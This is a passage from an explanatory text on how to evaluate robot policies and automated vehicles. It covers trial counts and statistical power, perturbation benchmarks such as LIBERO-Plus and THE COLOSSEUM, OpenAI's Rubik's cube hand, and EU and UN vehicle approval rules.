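The differences in success counts among the four seeds could be due to chance (p = 0.057 in a test of all four). Comparing only the worst seed, with 1 success in ten, and the last and best seed, with 7, gives p = 0.02, but this pair was chosen after seeing the results. Taken alone, 1 success in ten is consistent with a true success rate of 2% to 40%, and 7 in ten with a rate of 40% to 89%.

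There is stronger evidence that the seeds differed in how often the arm started (p = 0.001). The demonstrations began with a pause of about three seconds, and some policies had apparently learned to stay still. Another policy, Diffusion Policy, had the same fault and failed to start in 106 of 110 trials. Removing the pause from its training data reduced this to 15 of 150. Recording how far each attempt got therefore revealed more than counting successes, and needed no extra trials.

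Retesting showed that a single trial provides little information. When the same trained policy attempted the same ten arrangements twice, its score changed by 2 on average. The result changed for 40 of 120 arrangements, close to the 44 expected if the arrangement had no effect.

Ten trials per policy can be enough to detect a very large difference. One way of fine-tuning a larger model, π0.5, succeeded in 0 of 10 trials, and another succeeded in 9 of 10. In further tests with other amounts of training data, the first method succeeded in 4 of 110 trials and the second in 130 of 200. Smaller differences require far more trials. By the usual formula for comparing two rates, distinguishing 40% from 60% takes about 95 trials per policy, and distinguishing 45% from 55% takes about 390.

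In *PAVE*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran 100 real trials per task for each of three training seeds. On a pouring task, their method averaged 92.0% and the comparison version 84.7%, with standard deviations between seeds of 2.0 and 1.5 points respectively. That difference is fairly convincing. On a tidying task, the averages were 85.7% and 80.0%, but the new method's scores varied more, and three seeds are too few to be sure of the gain.

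### Disturbing one thing at a time

Researchers can also use a simulator to find out which changes a policy tolerates before running it on a robot. LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks for robot arms, normally tests policies on the tasks they trained on. LIBERO-Plus varies seven factors in those tasks, including the camera's position, the robot's starting pose and the wording of the instruction.

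According to Gao and colleagues, one well-known policy that used a single fixed camera succeeded in 95.3% of standard trials but only 16.8% of trials in which the camera was moved. Changing the instructions usually had little effect, but further tests suggested that this was because the policies often ignored them.

On a similar benchmark, LIBERO-PRO, success rates fell from above 90% to zero. Some policies made the same movements even when the scene had changed, so they had probably memorised them. Another audit found that a fairly small model that could not read instructions came close to the best scores on the original LIBERO.

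The survey's rule is that "generalization claims must match tested shifts." Success with a moved camera is therefore not evidence that a model can handle a heavier cup or several changes at once. In THE COLOSSEUM, a simulated benchmark with 14 kinds of disturbance, five models lost 30–50% of their performance under single changes and at least 75% under combined changes.

These tests are simulated, so the performance losses may differ on a real robot. THE COLOSSEUM compared simulated and real responses to the disturbances for one policy on four tasks. Agreement was moderate, with the simulated results accounting for about 61% of the variation in the real ones (R² = 0.614). Simulation can therefore suggest which disturbances to test first on the robot, but it can't replace those tests.

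### A robot hand and a Rubik's cube

OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) describes what is probably the best-known robot controlled by a policy trained with reinforcement learning in simulation. A conventional program worked out which moves would solve the cube, and the policy had to carry them out with a five-fingered hand. The policy trained entirely in simulation with domain randomisation, which varied physical parameters such as the cube's size and friction over ranges that widened automatically as the policy improved.

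On the physical hand, the researchers gave each policy ten attempts at a sequence of 43 steps, where a step meant turning a face or flipping the whole cube. A policy trained with manually chosen ranges completed 1.8 steps on average. The best policy, which also trained for much longer, averaged 26.8. Using a cube with built-in sensors, it got at least halfway in six of the ten attempts and finished the sequence in two.

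The "20% success rate" is a rough estimate, because two successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true rate of 6% to 51%. The ten attempts are still strong evidence that the transfer worked, since a policy that could not control a real cube would be very unlikely to complete 43 steps even once.

The length of the task helps to explain why the rate was low. If every step were equally hard, a 20% chance of completing all 43 would require a success rate of

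0.2^(1/43) ≈ 96.3%

on each step. Suppose the same policy managed 99.5% per step in simulation. It would then finish 81% of its simulated attempts. A gap of about three points per step, which would be hard to notice in a short test, becomes a gap of about 60 points over the full sequence. For a long task, a team should therefore compare simulation and reality over the whole task as well as over its parts.

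### Approving automated vehicles

Regulators of automated vehicles face the same problem with higher stakes. In the European Union, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out how authorities approve fully automated vehicles for uses such as carrying passengers within a fixed area, driving set routes between two hubs and parking automatically. The European Commission amended it in 2026, partly to widen its scope and align its definitions with UN rules.

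The original regulation combines several kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What it is meant to show |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer's safety analysis | The design deals with foreseeable hazards and adds no risk overall compared with human-driven vehicles |
| Simulation | The vehicle copes with situations that are difficult to test on a track or road |
| Track tests | The vehicle handles specified manoeuvres and obstacles |
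| Road tests | The vehicle copes with real junctions, traffic rules and roadworks |
| Monitoring after approval | Problems that the tests missed come to light |

A manufacturer that uses simulation has to show that the simulated results agree with physical tests for the situations in question. Even then, simulation cannot replace the required physical tests. These requirements are sensible given research on robots, which shows that a simulator that works well for one set of policies or tasks may fail on another.

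In the track tests, the vehicle must avoid a pedestrian crossing at 5 km/h and a cyclist crossing at 15 km/h. It must also keep a safe distance when the vehicle in front brakes hard, but must not brake sharply for a manhole cover. Testers also create faults to check how the vehicle reacts. The authority chooses the combinations of speed, obstacle and road curvature, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to tune the vehicle to a known test.

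These tests cannot directly measure the rate of rare accidents. By the 3/n rule, showing with 95% confidence that a vehicle has fewer than one serious crash per million kilometres would take about 3 million kilometres without a serious crash, while the lane-keeping test has to last at least five minutes. Track and road tests can show that a vehicle lacks a basic skill, but until enough data from daily use is available, the claim that it is at least as safe as a human driver has to rest largely on the manufacturer's analysis and simulations. The regulation therefore requires manufacturers to keep collecting data and to report safety problems after approval.

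Similar rules may soon apply much more widely. In June 2026 a UN forum approved global rules that also call for simulation, track tests and real-world trials, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). A UN regulation on approving automated driving systems was still pending in early December. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries and organisations object within six months, according to a notice from the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July.
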